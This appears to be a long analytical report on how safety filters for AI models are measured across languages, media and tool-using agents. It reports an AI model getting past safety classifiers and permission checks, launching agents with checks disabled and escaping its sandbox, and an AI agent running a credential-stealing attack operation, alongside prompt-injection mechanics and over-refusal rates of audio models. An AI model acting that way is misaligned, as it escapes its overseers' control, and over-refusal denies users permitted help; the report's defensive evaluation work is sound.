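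*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that false alarms are well above the English rate in every language group, but it takes the English rate of 4.3% from a different set of benchmarks. On PolyGuardPrompts itself, English does slightly worse than the European languages and about as well as Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The serious failures are therefore confined to Hindi and Thai. Non-Latin script alone cannot explain them, because Arabic and Chinese do not show the same failures.

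It is unclear why protection was weaker in Hindi and Thai. The developers suggest that their language groups had the smallest shares of harmful training examples (28.7% and 30.1%), but by the developers' own figures, the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group (25.4%) and the European group (26.7%) had smaller shares and did far better. Adding harmful examples may therefore not improve protection in Hindi and Thai.

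CREST relies on similarity between languages to avoid training on each one. Bansal and Mishra sorted 100 languages into eight clusters by how the encoder represents them, then trained on one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster. There is decent evidence that this works on their tests. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 on Sindhi prompts, while one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. The larger CREST model averaged 82.6 to 86.3 in 11 languages that were not in its safety training, compared with 86.3 in English.

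These are F1 scores, which do not show misses and false alarms separately. HaloGuard's main problem in Hindi is false alarms, but its F1 of 66.2 does not show this. A customer who sees a low CREST score cannot tell whether the filter would let harmful requests through or block honest users. The tests in other languages were also mostly machine translations of English ones. The larger CREST model scored only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset that was collected rather than translated, but that dataset also tests cultural norms that the model may not have learned in any language.

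### Comparing lists of supported languages

Bansal and Mishra list 8 supported languages for Meta's Llama Guard 3, 17 for PolyGuard, 29 for DuoGuard and 100 for CREST. These counts are based on different criteria, so the longest list does not necessarily indicate the broadest protection. PolyGuard's 17 languages appear in both its training data and its test set. HaloGuard was trained on 46 languages, including seven African ones, but the PolyGuardPrompts test set covers only English and 16 other languages, none of them African.

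Protection can also differ greatly among the languages a filter lists as supported. In Bansal and Mishra's tests, DuoGuard's average F1 was 76.9 in German and 61.4 in Italian, both on its list. Llama Guard 3, whose list is less than a third as long, scored between 82.8 and 84.1 in all five European languages they compared. A list would be more useful if it gave a miss rate and a false alarm rate for each language and separately marked languages that the filter accepts but nobody has tested.

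### A good average that hides a bad language

HaloGuard's average false alarm rate shows why separate rates matter. The 17 languages contribute equally:

(22.1 + 10 × 16.2 + 3 × 22.5 + 22.9 + 68.5 + 62.7) / 17 = 23.9

This is so close to the English rate of 22.1% that someone who saw only those two figures would think the filter treats languages about equally, even though it blocks more than two thirds of harmless requests in Hindi.

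A miss rate averaged across languages can be misleading, because an attacker can choose the language. If a filter misses 2% of harmful requests in nine languages and 40% in a tenth, its plain average is 5.8%. If only 1% of harmful traffic is in the tenth language, the average weighted by traffic is 2.4%. But anyone with a translation tool can send every request in the tenth language and get 40% of them through. Developers should therefore publish the rate for the worst language they cover as well as the average, and test each language enough for that rate to be reliable.

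*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a paper on text classification in general, recommends setting a threshold and reporting results separately for each language. For HaloGuard, a higher threshold in Hindi would reduce false alarms but let through more than the current 5.8% of harmful requests. Separate thresholds also require language-identification software, which is less accurate for low-resource languages.

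### Scripts, mixed languages and dialects

Even a claim limited to one language can be too broad. People write Bangla in its own script, in Latin letters, or mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) prepared the same prompts in all three forms and measured how many of the 1,351 unsafe ones each guard let through.

| Guard | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Latin letters |
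|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

Changing the prompts to Latin letters roughly doubled the miss rates of two guards and slightly lowered Llama Guard 3's. The absolute rates probably overstate the guards' failures, because the "unsafe" prompts include insults that don't ask for harmful help, and a guard may not be instructed to block those. The insults don't explain the doubling, since the prompts were the same in every column.

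Mixing in another language had little effect here, but software made the mixed prompts by replacing individual words, and real speakers mix languages differently. On a separate set of mixed-language prompts, Bansal and Mishra found F1 scores ranging from 53.1 for DuoGuard to 93.2 for the smaller CREST model. *Going PLACES* (2026) studied prompts for image generators that people had written in mixed languages. For 2.13% of the prompts, a filter flagged the English translation but passed the mixed original. Because this is a share of all prompts, the share of harmful prompts that the filter missed could be considerably higher.

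Kabir and colleagues also trained their own guard, which missed 1% or less in every form, but this result may not carry over to ordinary users. Of the 698 safe prompts in the test set, 576 were customer complaints that the researchers had made from product reviews using templates, and the training and test prompts came from the same sources. The guard may partly have learned to recognise customer complaints, much as Fomin's probes may have learned to recognise datasets.

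A language model can seem safe in Latin-letter Bangla partly because it doesn't understand the prompts. Command A+ rarely helped with harmful requests in that form, but it responded appropriately to only 25.2% of the merely offensive prompts, compared with 71.0% in Bangla script, which suggests that it often failed to understand them. A newer version that understands Latin-letter Bangla better could lose this protection.

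Dialects raise the same difficulty. *SalamahBench* (2026) notes that some Arabic safety datasets test only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, although its results vary substantially between varieties. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues had native speakers write prompts in the standard variety and five dialects. Their best classifier scored an F1 of 0.95 overall but only 0.85 on Moroccan Arabic. Moroccan prompts made up about a tenth of the test set, so their lower score had little effect on the overall score.

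The high scores on some other dialects may overstate the classifier's accuracy. By the dataset's counts, every safe prompt in Palestinian and Algerian Arabic belongs to the adult-content category, which has no unsafe prompts in those dialects, so a classifier could separate safe from unsafe prompts by recognising the topic. In Moroccan Arabic, safe and unsafe prompts share topics such as self-harm, so the classifier had to make a harder distinction. The ten-point gap may therefore reflect the choice of prompts as well as the dialect.

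### Translated test sets

Most multilingual tests are translated from English prompts, because translation is cheap and lets testers compare the same request across languages. But translation can remove the slang, local references and indirect phrasing that real users use. If the developer also used machine translation for the training examples, as Bansal and Mishra did, the classifier may have learned to classify translated text better than ordinary writing.

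Software that checks translations can fail in the languages where testers need it most. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to verify that translations kept the harmful intent of the original. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review and another check found accurate. The developers turned the verification off for Amharic and several other African languages, leaving weaker checks on that part of the data.

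Writing the test directly in each language avoids translation errors. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 13 language settings, using language models to generate prompts from local AI regulations in the original language. This captures rules that an English test would omit, such as those specific to one country. But generated text differs from text written by native speakers, and human annotators agreed with the dataset's labels only 81.6% of the time on average.

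Tests written separately for each language also make languages harder to compare. If a filter misses 3% of the French prompts and 9% of the Korean ones, the Korean prompts may be more difficult. Translated prompts reduce that problem but introduce translation errors, and Zhang and colleagues know of no dataset that is natively written, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts. A developer could use translated prompts to look for gaps between languages and natively written prompts to estimate the error rates that speakers of each language will encounter.

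## Images, audio and files

A modality is a channel by which content reaches a model or leaves it, such as text, images, audio or video. Files can mix several, since a slide deck may contain text, pictures and sound. Most of the error rates given so far describe typed text. A rate measured on text can fail to hold for other media in three ways:

- The filter doesn't read the channel, or reads only part of it.
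- The harm lies in the combination of picture and words, and neither is harmful alone.
- Software converts the content to text before the filter sees it, and conversion errors add to the filter's own.

### What "supports images" can mean

Like "supported languages", "supports images" can mean that a filter accepts images, that someone has tested it on them, or that its developer claims an error rate for them.

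OpenAI's free moderation model accepts text and images. But according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), seven of the model's 13 harm categories, including hate, harassment and advice on illegal acts, cover only text. If a customer sends an image alone, the model returns a score of 0 for those seven, according to OpenAI's guide. A customer could mistake that for a clean result, although the response also lists which media each score applies to. OpenAI publishes performance scores for all 13 categories under the heading "text only", so none of them measure performance on images, even for the six categories that cover images.

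Amazon Web Services (AWS) claims that its Bedrock Guardrails service helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content. This figure combines text and images, so protection could be much weaker for one than for the other.

Meta gives separate rates for Llama Guard 4, an open guard classifier for text and images. The table uses figures from Meta's model card, which NVIDIA reproduces.

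| Input | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 31% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 57% | 3% |
| Text with one image | 59% | 9% |
| Text with several images | 39% | 9% |

Meta measured these rates on models' answers, using its own test sets. The sets differ, so images may not explain the whole gap between 31% and 59%. Still, the English text rate is clearly a poor guide to how the filter handles a prompt with one picture. Meta also reports that Llama Guard 4 catches 20 percentage points more than its predecessor on prompts with several images. But the older model accepted only one image, so Meta gave it only the last one in each prompt.

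Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* adds that Llama Guard 4 is not designed to classify an image without text, that the text should be in English, and that the model does not support AI-generated images. When *SingGuard* (2026) tested guards on images alone, Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 below 0.7 on most of the test sets. The test was outside Meta's stated conditions, so the scores don't refute its claims, but they matter to anyone who wants to screen photo uploads.

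The older Llama Guard 3 Vision scored only 0.0025 on pictures of weapons in the same test. A difference in policy may explain much of this low score. Llama Guard's weapons category covers help with weapons of mass destruction, and an ordinary photo of a gun does not obviously violate it.

### Content that the filter never reads

Moderation services publish detailed limits on what they can process. The table compares the limits in Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, Microsoft's guide to moderating images with text, and Alibaba Cloud's *Multimodal Content Moderation Service*.

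| Service | Accepts | Does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | Text, PDF and Office files, and one JPEG, PNG or BMP image per request | Audio, video, images inside files, prompts that combine text and an image |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Text, and up to 20 PNG or JPEG images per request | Images, unless the customer turns that option on; text in an image after the first 100 words |
| Microsoft Azure | An image with up to 1,000 characters of attached text | Text in the image after the first 1,000 characters; later frames of an animation |
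| Alibaba Cloud | Up to 5,000 characters and 30 images | Later frames of a GIF |

The first three services limit each image to 4 MB. Limits can differ between services from the same company. For example, Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* accepts 10,000 characters when it checks text alone. Neither Google's overview nor Microsoft's guide gives an error rate for any medium.

A customer needs to know what happens when content exceeds a filter's limits, as with a car that leaves the conditions it was designed for (its operational design domain, or ODD). Google Cloud's service skips files and images over 4 MB. Most of its filters can screen about 262,000 characters of text. If a longer text produces no match, the service returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND". The customer's software can then block the request or send it to a person, but software that blocks only on a match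 will let the request through.

AWS's *GuardrailImageCoverage* describes a similar signal for images: the number of images in a request that the service checked, out of the total. Microsoft cuts off excess text in an image. The response fields in its guide include only harm categories and severity levels, with no warning that text is missing.

These limits can change quickly. In August 2026, Google Cloud's documentation gave a limit of 10,000 tokens (about 40,000 characters) for filters that now accept 65,536 tokens. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects the service. Google Cloud says that when Model Armor runs inside its other products, it scans only text, except in Gemini Enterprise, where it also scans documents. A customer who read only the main overview might wrongly expect Model Armor to check images in those products.

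### Measured rates in each medium

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of guards that read several media. It uses about 184,000 samples from 37 existing datasets and covers 15 models, of which seven are general-purpose models asked to act as guards and eight are dedicated guards. The table gives averages across the models. "Suspicious wording" means harmless media with harmless instructions phrased like those in known attacks, and "blank" means that the researchers replaced the content with filler words, an empty picture or silence.

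| Medium | Miss rate | False alarms: ordinary questions | False alarms: suspicious wording | False alarms: blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 14% | 10% | – | 17% |
| Image | 11% | 17% | 46% | 26% |
| Audio | 10% | 12% | 29% | 23% |
| Video | 58% | 15% | 39% | 8% |

The guards missed far more harm in video than in any other medium. The average understates this because it includes two of the 13 models tested on video that caught nearly everything but also flagged at least half of the blank videos. The other 11 missed about 69% on average. When harmful videos came with both text and audio, the average miss rate was 7%, perhaps because the words revealed the harm.

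The false alarms on blank content show that some guards react to something other than harm. They were concentrated in certain models, and six of the 15 never flagged a blank image. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard, it caught more harmful content, but its false alarm rate on blank images rose from 19% to 49%.

A good result on one video test may not carry over to another. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard trained on text, images, video and audio. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the guard's larger version caught every harmful item in a dataset that pairs videos with questions, but only 8% of harmful videos without text. It also flagged 47% of ordinary video questions, which helps explain the perfect score.

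Several of the models in this comparison, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, are well behind the current ones, so the absolute rates may be out of date.

### Harm in the combination of picture and words

Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, a catalogue page for Meta's guard, gives the example of a user who sends a picture and asks "how do I buy this". Whether the question is harmful depends on the picture. Meta found that its guard missed more harmful content and raised more false alarms when classifying such prompts than when classifying the model's answers. An answer usually has to name what the prompt only showed in the picture, so checking answers avoids part of the problem.

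*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) tests for this with sets of four, made by crossing two images with two requests. In an invented example, the developer wants to block only one of the four combinations:

| | "How do I buy this?" | "What is this called?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a bicycle | Allow | Allow |
| Photo of an illegal machine gun | Block | Allow |

A guard that ignores the picture has to treat both purchase questions alike, so it gets at most three of the four right. A guard that allows everything also gets three right. The tester should therefore measure both a guard's overall accuracy and how many sets it gets completely right.

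*CSR-Bench* (2026) points out that the examples in many older tests are often unsafe because of the text or the image alone, so a model can pass without combining the two. The SIUO dataset is an exception. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as pairing harmless text with harmless images whose combined meaning can lead to unsafe answers. The 15 models that Wang and colleagues tested caught an average of only 39% of these pairs.

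Some of the better SIUO results came from models that flagged almost everything. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B caught 69% of the SIUO cases but also flagged 93% of ordinary questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 71% and flagged only 2% of ordinary questions, so a guard can do much better than the average while rarely blocking honest users.

The guard from *OmniGuard* (2025), designed for any mixture of media, raised few false alarms but was weak at catching harmful content that combined text with an image. Its larger version caught 93% of harmful content sent as an image alone, 44% of that sent as text with an image, and 8% of the SIUO pairs. A claim that it "catches 93% of harmful images" would mislead most chatbot operators, because their users usually send a picture with a question.

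### Content converted to text first

A developer with a good text filter can extend it to speech by transcribing the audio. Suppose the filter catches 95% of harmful text and the transcription preserves the meaning of 90% of harmful clips. If the filter never catches a garbled clip, it catches

0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

of harmful clips. The miss rate has almost tripled, from 5% to 14.5%. More generally, if transcription preserves a share p of the clips, the filter catches a share c of those, and it still catches a share g of the garbled ones, then

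share caught = pc + (1 − p)g

With g at 50%, the result is 90.5%. The calculation assumes that the filter handles accurate transcripts as well as it handles typed text. Clips with garbled transcripts are dangerous only if the main model receives the original audio. If it receives the same garbled transcript as the filter, it probably cannot give the harmful help.

In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) describe a guard that transcribes speech and passes the transcript to a text classifier. Because transcripts contain recognition errors and lose punctuation, they trained the classifier partly on text that software had read aloud and then transcribed. They report that this substantially improved its performance on transcripts.

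Even a perfect transcript omits gunfire, screams and whether a speaker sounds like a child or a celebrity. Kang and colleagues therefore added a second classifier that scores the audio itself. Simple rules combine its scores with the transcript's, for example by blocking a clip if the voice is probably a child's and the words are probably sexual. These rules can catch clips that are harmful because of how the sound and words combine, but only if someone thought to list that combination.

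On Kang and colleagues' own speech test, AudioGuard correctly identified both the sound risk and the content risk in 83.2% of clips, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3 and 28.9% for GPT-Audio. Flagging a clip for the wrong reason counts as an error, so Gemini 3 did not necessarily let the other 64% through. The researchers kept only harmful clips that ordinary transcript moderation had failed to flag, so the test understates how useful transcripts would be in normal traffic.

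Some of the paper's figures also conflict: on one set of clips, AudioGuard gets both parts right 89.0% of the time but the sound part only 79.0% of the time, which should be impossible. There are strong general reasons to listen to the sound, but the size of the reported advantage is uncertain.

### Refusal with audio and image models

Some models take audio directly, without a transcript, and may refuse a spoken request themselves. They are usually built on a text model. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) finds that their refusal depends mostly on this text model and hardly at all on the tested parts that connect it to the speech input. This suggests that refusal learned from text can carry over to speech, but it doesn't show that this happens reliably.

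In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied six audio models on three collections of audio jailbreaks. The models' internal activations contained information about the risk even when the models failed to refuse. The researchers used a probe on those activations to switch on extra safety components, which reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% with only a slight increase in false refusals.

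Background sound can also make a harmful-sounding request harmless. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) pairs 500 alarming spoken sentences with background sounds that explain them, such as those of an emergency response or a game. Human raters checked a sample and judged 92% of the sentences harmful on their own and 95.3% of the full clips harmless.

Yang and colleagues tested 12 models, which wrongly refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the clips with background sound. The paper also gives a score that combines this rate with the share of harmful sentences refused when played alone, so readers can calculate that share. The table shows five of the models.

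| Model | Harmless clips refused | Harmful sentences refused (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8% | 83% |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 20.2% | 26% |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0% | 90% |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.2% | 83% |

GPT-Audio refused the same sentences about equally often with and without the background that made them harmless. GPT-Audio-Mini has one of the lowest false refusal rates, but mainly because it seldom refuses anything. The clips are deliberately difficult, so these results don't show how often a model refuses ordinary spoken requests.

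Refusal training can also fail to carry over to the images a model produces. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) describes a model that generates both text and images and was trained, on text alone, to refuse requests about a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject. The model refused 89% of requests that named the subject, but could still draw it when a request used an unusual expression for it. The researchers call this safeguard naive, and a classifier that checked the finished images might have caught them.

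## Filters around agents that use tools

A chatbot's filter checks what the user sends and what the model answers. An AI agent's filter has more to check, because the agent uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task over many steps. Much of what the agent reads comes from web pages, files and tool results that the user did not write. Its outputs include actions, such as sending a file or deleting a record, which can do harm immediately. A series of actions can also do harm even if each one looks harmless.

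Stopping an agent safely is also harder than stopping a chatbot. When a filter blocks a chatbot's answer, the user goes without it. If it stops an agent halfway through moving a customer database, it may leave half the records in the wrong place. The developer therefore has to decide what happens to unfinished work, much as a carmaker decides what a car does when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD).

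### The unit that a filter judges

A filter's unit of judgement is the amount of activity that gets a single verdict.

| Unit | What the filter receives |
|---|---|
| Prompt | One message from the user |
| Exchange | One message and the model's answer |
| Conversation | All messages and answers in one session |
| Action record | The user's task, the agent's actions and the results from its tools |
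| Account | Activity from many sessions, perhaps over weeks |

Suppose an employee wants to sell the company's customer list to a competitor, and has an agent do the work through four requests, each in a new session:

1. Export the customer list to a spreadsheet.
2. Remove customers who have closed their accounts.
3. Create a shared folder for an outside consultant.
4. Move this month's spreadsheets into the shared folder.

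These are all ordinary office tasks, so a filter that checks prompts, exchanges or single sessions has little basis for blocking any of them. A filter that checks the whole account could detect that the complete list had gone to an outsider, though it might still be unable to tell whether the company had approved this.

Suppose testers stage 100 such thefts. If they label the 400 requests individually, every correct label is "harmless", and a filter that allows all 400 makes no errors. If they label each theft as a whole, the same filter misses all 100.

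Rates also depend on the unit when individual steps do look suspicious. If a filter has an independent 20% chance of catching each of a theft's four steps, it misses 80% of steps but only 0.8⁴ = 41% of thefts. Similarly, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions would interrupt 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% of harmless tasks that take 50 actions. These calculations assume that steps are independent, which real steps are not, but a false alarm rate that is fine for a chatbot could still make an agent very annoying to use.

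### Guards trained on one form of a case

Guard classifiers that work well on prompts can fail badly on action records. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *UNIGUARD* by training one guard on several forms of the same case. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets of prompts and answers, and had a language model rewrite each case as a longer conversation, as the record of one agent, and as the record of several agents working together. They then retrained the smallest version of Qwen3Guard on all five forms and called the result UniGuard.

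The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for UniGuard and other guards on three benchmarks. ATBench contains long action records. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench test whether a guard can tell if behaviour breaks a policy supplied with the case.

| Guard | Main training or purpose | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and answers | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
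| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and answers | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Action records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose model | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | All five forms | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The small Qwen3Guard scored 85.2 on one standard set of prompts but 9.8 on ATBench, probably because it labelled nearly every action record safe. The two benchmarks also contain different cases, so the change from prompts to action records may not explain the whole drop. Still, a customer who relied on the prompt score would badly overestimate how well the guard protects an agent.

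Retraining raised Qwen3Guard's average across the three benchmarks from 23.6 to 68.7, while its scores on ordinary prompts and answers fell by only 0.35 points on average. Pham and colleagues added two techniques to ordinary training. One makes the guard's internal representations of the same case more alike across forms. The other corrects its confidence. For each form of a case, training compares the guard's confidence with

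r = average probability that the guard gives the correct label in the case's other forms

If the guard is 95% confident about an action record but r is only 60%, training pushes its confidence down. This matters because developers often use a guard's confidence to decide which cases to send to a person. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the gap between the guard's confidence and its accuracy fell from 43 percentage points to 8.

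Most of the improvement in F1 seems to come from training on several forms of data. A version without either technique averaged 55.7, achieving about 70% of the total gain. In other tests, removing the agent records from the training data hurt performance more than removing prompts, answers or conversations.

UniGuard's F1 scores call for some caution. A guard that flagged everything would score 66.7 on a benchmark where half the records are unsafe, and UniGuard and GPT-5.2 score about the same on ATBench. The rewritten training cases may also be simpler than real agents' work. Pham and colleagues do not claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new tools or policies.

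### Judges that react to wording

Testers often measure an agent's safety by giving another language model the action record and a written policy, then asking whether the agent broke the policy. Any inconsistency in this judge affects the measured violation rate. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether judges change their verdicts when the policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. They altered sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved exceptions to the front, and three annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same.

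Language models sometimes give different answers to identical inputs, so the researchers subtracted this background variation:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after rewording − share that change on a plain rerun

For the four small judges in the main test, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, excess flips were as high as 9.1%. Changing the policy from strict to lenient flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges did respond to the policy's content. Given the gap between 9.1% and 32%, Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength seems too strong. Still, between 18% and 43% of the judges' flips came from harmless rewording on clear cases, where verdicts had no good reason to change.

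A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no excess flips after harmless rewording, but 31% of its flips were on clear cases with an equivalent policy. Because that is a share of flips rather than of all verdicts, the judge could still be quite stable overall.

These results may overstate how often verdicts flip in typical cases, because the researchers deliberately made half of their main sample ambiguous, whereas only about a tenth of the source dataset is. But even a few flips can matter, and small judges are attractive because testers can run them cheaply on many records. If rewording the policy changed 91 of 1,000 verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe", the measured rate of unsafe behaviour would fall by 9.1 percentage points even though the agent had done the same things. A developer who publishes such a rate should also publish the policy's exact text and the judge's version.

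### Misuse and prompt injection

A filter around an agent has to guard against two kinds of attacker. In misuse, the attacker is the user, who wants a harmful result. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user may be honest. Injection can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them.

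A low miss rate for misuse is weak evidence that a filter will catch injected instructions. A misuse filter checks for harmful goals, but an injected instruction may call for a normally harmless action, such as forwarding an email. The action is harmful only because the user did not want it, which a filter cannot determine from the action alone.

Checking users' identities does not help much against injection either, because the attacker is someone other than the user. It could also make a successful attack worse. If a developer relaxes the cyber filters for a verified security team, a third party who hijacks that team's agent benefits from the relaxed filters.

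An agent can also go beyond what its user wants when no attacker is involved. Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. These incidents made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, but at that rate a million completions could still include almost 100 of them.

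### Refusal in chat and in agent tasks

A model's refusals in chat and in agent tasks can change in different ways from one version to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5, and it refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as recent models. From the single-message result alone, a reader might have expected its refusals in agent tasks to weaken too.

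These tests did not use the same harmful goals in each setting, so they cannot show whether Mythos 5.1 refuses more reliably in chat or as an agent. A direct comparison would present each goal once as a question and once as a task with tools. Even then, the length of the task would matter, because a long task gives the safeguards more chances to interrupt. For example, the UK AI Security Institute could jailbreak Fable 5 for single questions about exploits, but not reliably for long tasks.

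How a model handles harmful requests also depends on its system prompt, the text that the operator places before the conversation. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of these requests. Anthropic found the same for Opus 5 when it compared claude.ai with direct access to the model without a system prompt. A refusal rate from claude.ai may therefore overstate how often an agent will refuse if a customer builds it with different instructions.

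### Injection rates by tool and number of attempts

Reported prompt injection success rates for the same model can vary widely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks got past Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 1.4% in its own browser test of the same model with improved safeguards.

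Part of the difference may come from the percentages measuring different things. Anthropic's attacker had 100 attempts in each browser environment, but the 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher. Gray Swan's 63% accounts for 100 attempts.

The tools an agent uses also make a large difference. The figures below come from VentureBeat, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 and later covered Opus 4.8.

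| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03% | 2.09% |

An agent running Opus 4.6 might be easy to hijack once it controls a screen, but a customer who read only the coding result would conclude that injection was a solved problem. Opus 4.8 seems to resist injection less well in coding than its predecessor, though the attackers or the coding environments may have differed. VentureBeat also reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse in a browser than in coding. That is plausible, since a browser agent reads pages that anyone can write and, as Anthropic points out, can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

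Newer models resist attacks far better. According to The Decoder, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tested. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. TechFeed reports that with a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, so allowing 15 attempts raised the rate about tenfold for both models. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this type of benchmark.

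These figures are not directly comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5. TechFeed says the newer benchmark replaced one on which Claude models had become almost too good to measure. The newer one covers coding, other tools and screen control, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attacks adapted to a particular model and its tools might succeed more often than a general collection. An average over three kinds of tools can also hide a weak result on one of them.

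### Misuse spread over many requests

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of many business customers whose data it had not previously kept. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that classifiers may detect espionage and data extortion only when they examine many requests together. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A filter that judged each request separately could easily miss such an operation.

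Banks, hospitals and other regulated customers often found it hard to let Anthropic keep their data. The company therefore developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026. Customers store their agents' inputs and outputs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for patterns of serious misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives examples such as signs of stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities.

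When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it sends an alert to the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that the alert contains neither prompts nor answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in the customer's own storage. Anthropic calls the alert a "Safety Case", though safety engineers use that term for a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations.

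Monitoring of this kind widens the unit from a single request to activity across sessions and accounts, so it could in principle connect the four steps of the customer-list theft. Whether it would raise an alert is less certain, because an employee selling a list may not resemble the serious misuse that Anthropic describes. Other limits follow from the design:

- Several steps may have to happen before there is a pattern to detect, so the alert can come after the harm.
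- A project that lasts longer than the rolling window never appears in it as a whole. Anthropic's announcement does not give the window's length.
- Alerts go to the customer. This works well for stolen credentials or a dishonest employee, but poorly if the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse.

The announcement also gives no miss rate or false alarm rate. Measuring either would require realistic sequences of requests over days or weeks, with a correct label for each whole sequence. Such tests are much harder to build than a list of harmful prompts. Monitoring across requests seems worth having despite these gaps, because a filter that judges each request separately has almost no evidence of harm when each one looks harmless on its own.

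### Conditions that a claim about an agent must fix

A claim about a filter around an agent has to state the filter's unit of judgement and whether the attacker is the user or a third party. It also has to state at least five other conditions that a claim about a chatbot's filter can often leave out.

| Condition | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A browser, but no email | The same model can resist injection with one tool and fail with another |
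| Permissions | May draft payments but not send them | They limit what a misused or hijacked agent can do |
| Length of task | Up to 50 actions | Errors accumulate, and a user can spread harm over more steps |
| Untrusted content | Public web pages, but no uploaded files | Every source gives third parties a place to plant instructions |
| Human approval | A person confirms each purchase | It can catch errors if the person understands the action and has time to check it |

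A filter's claims can rely on limits to an agent's permissions only if something other than the model enforces those limits. An instruction such as "do not open other folders" depends on the model obeying it, and an attacker may be able to make the model disobey. Technical barriers can also fail. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but testers should still check the barrier as well as the model's behaviour.

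The protection that human approval provides is hard to state precisely because it depends partly on the reviewer's workload. A person can examine two large payments a day, but may soon approve actions without reading them if there are 200 routine ones to confirm. The developer should therefore specify which actions need approval and what information the person receives, and should test the approval step with people who have a realistic workload.

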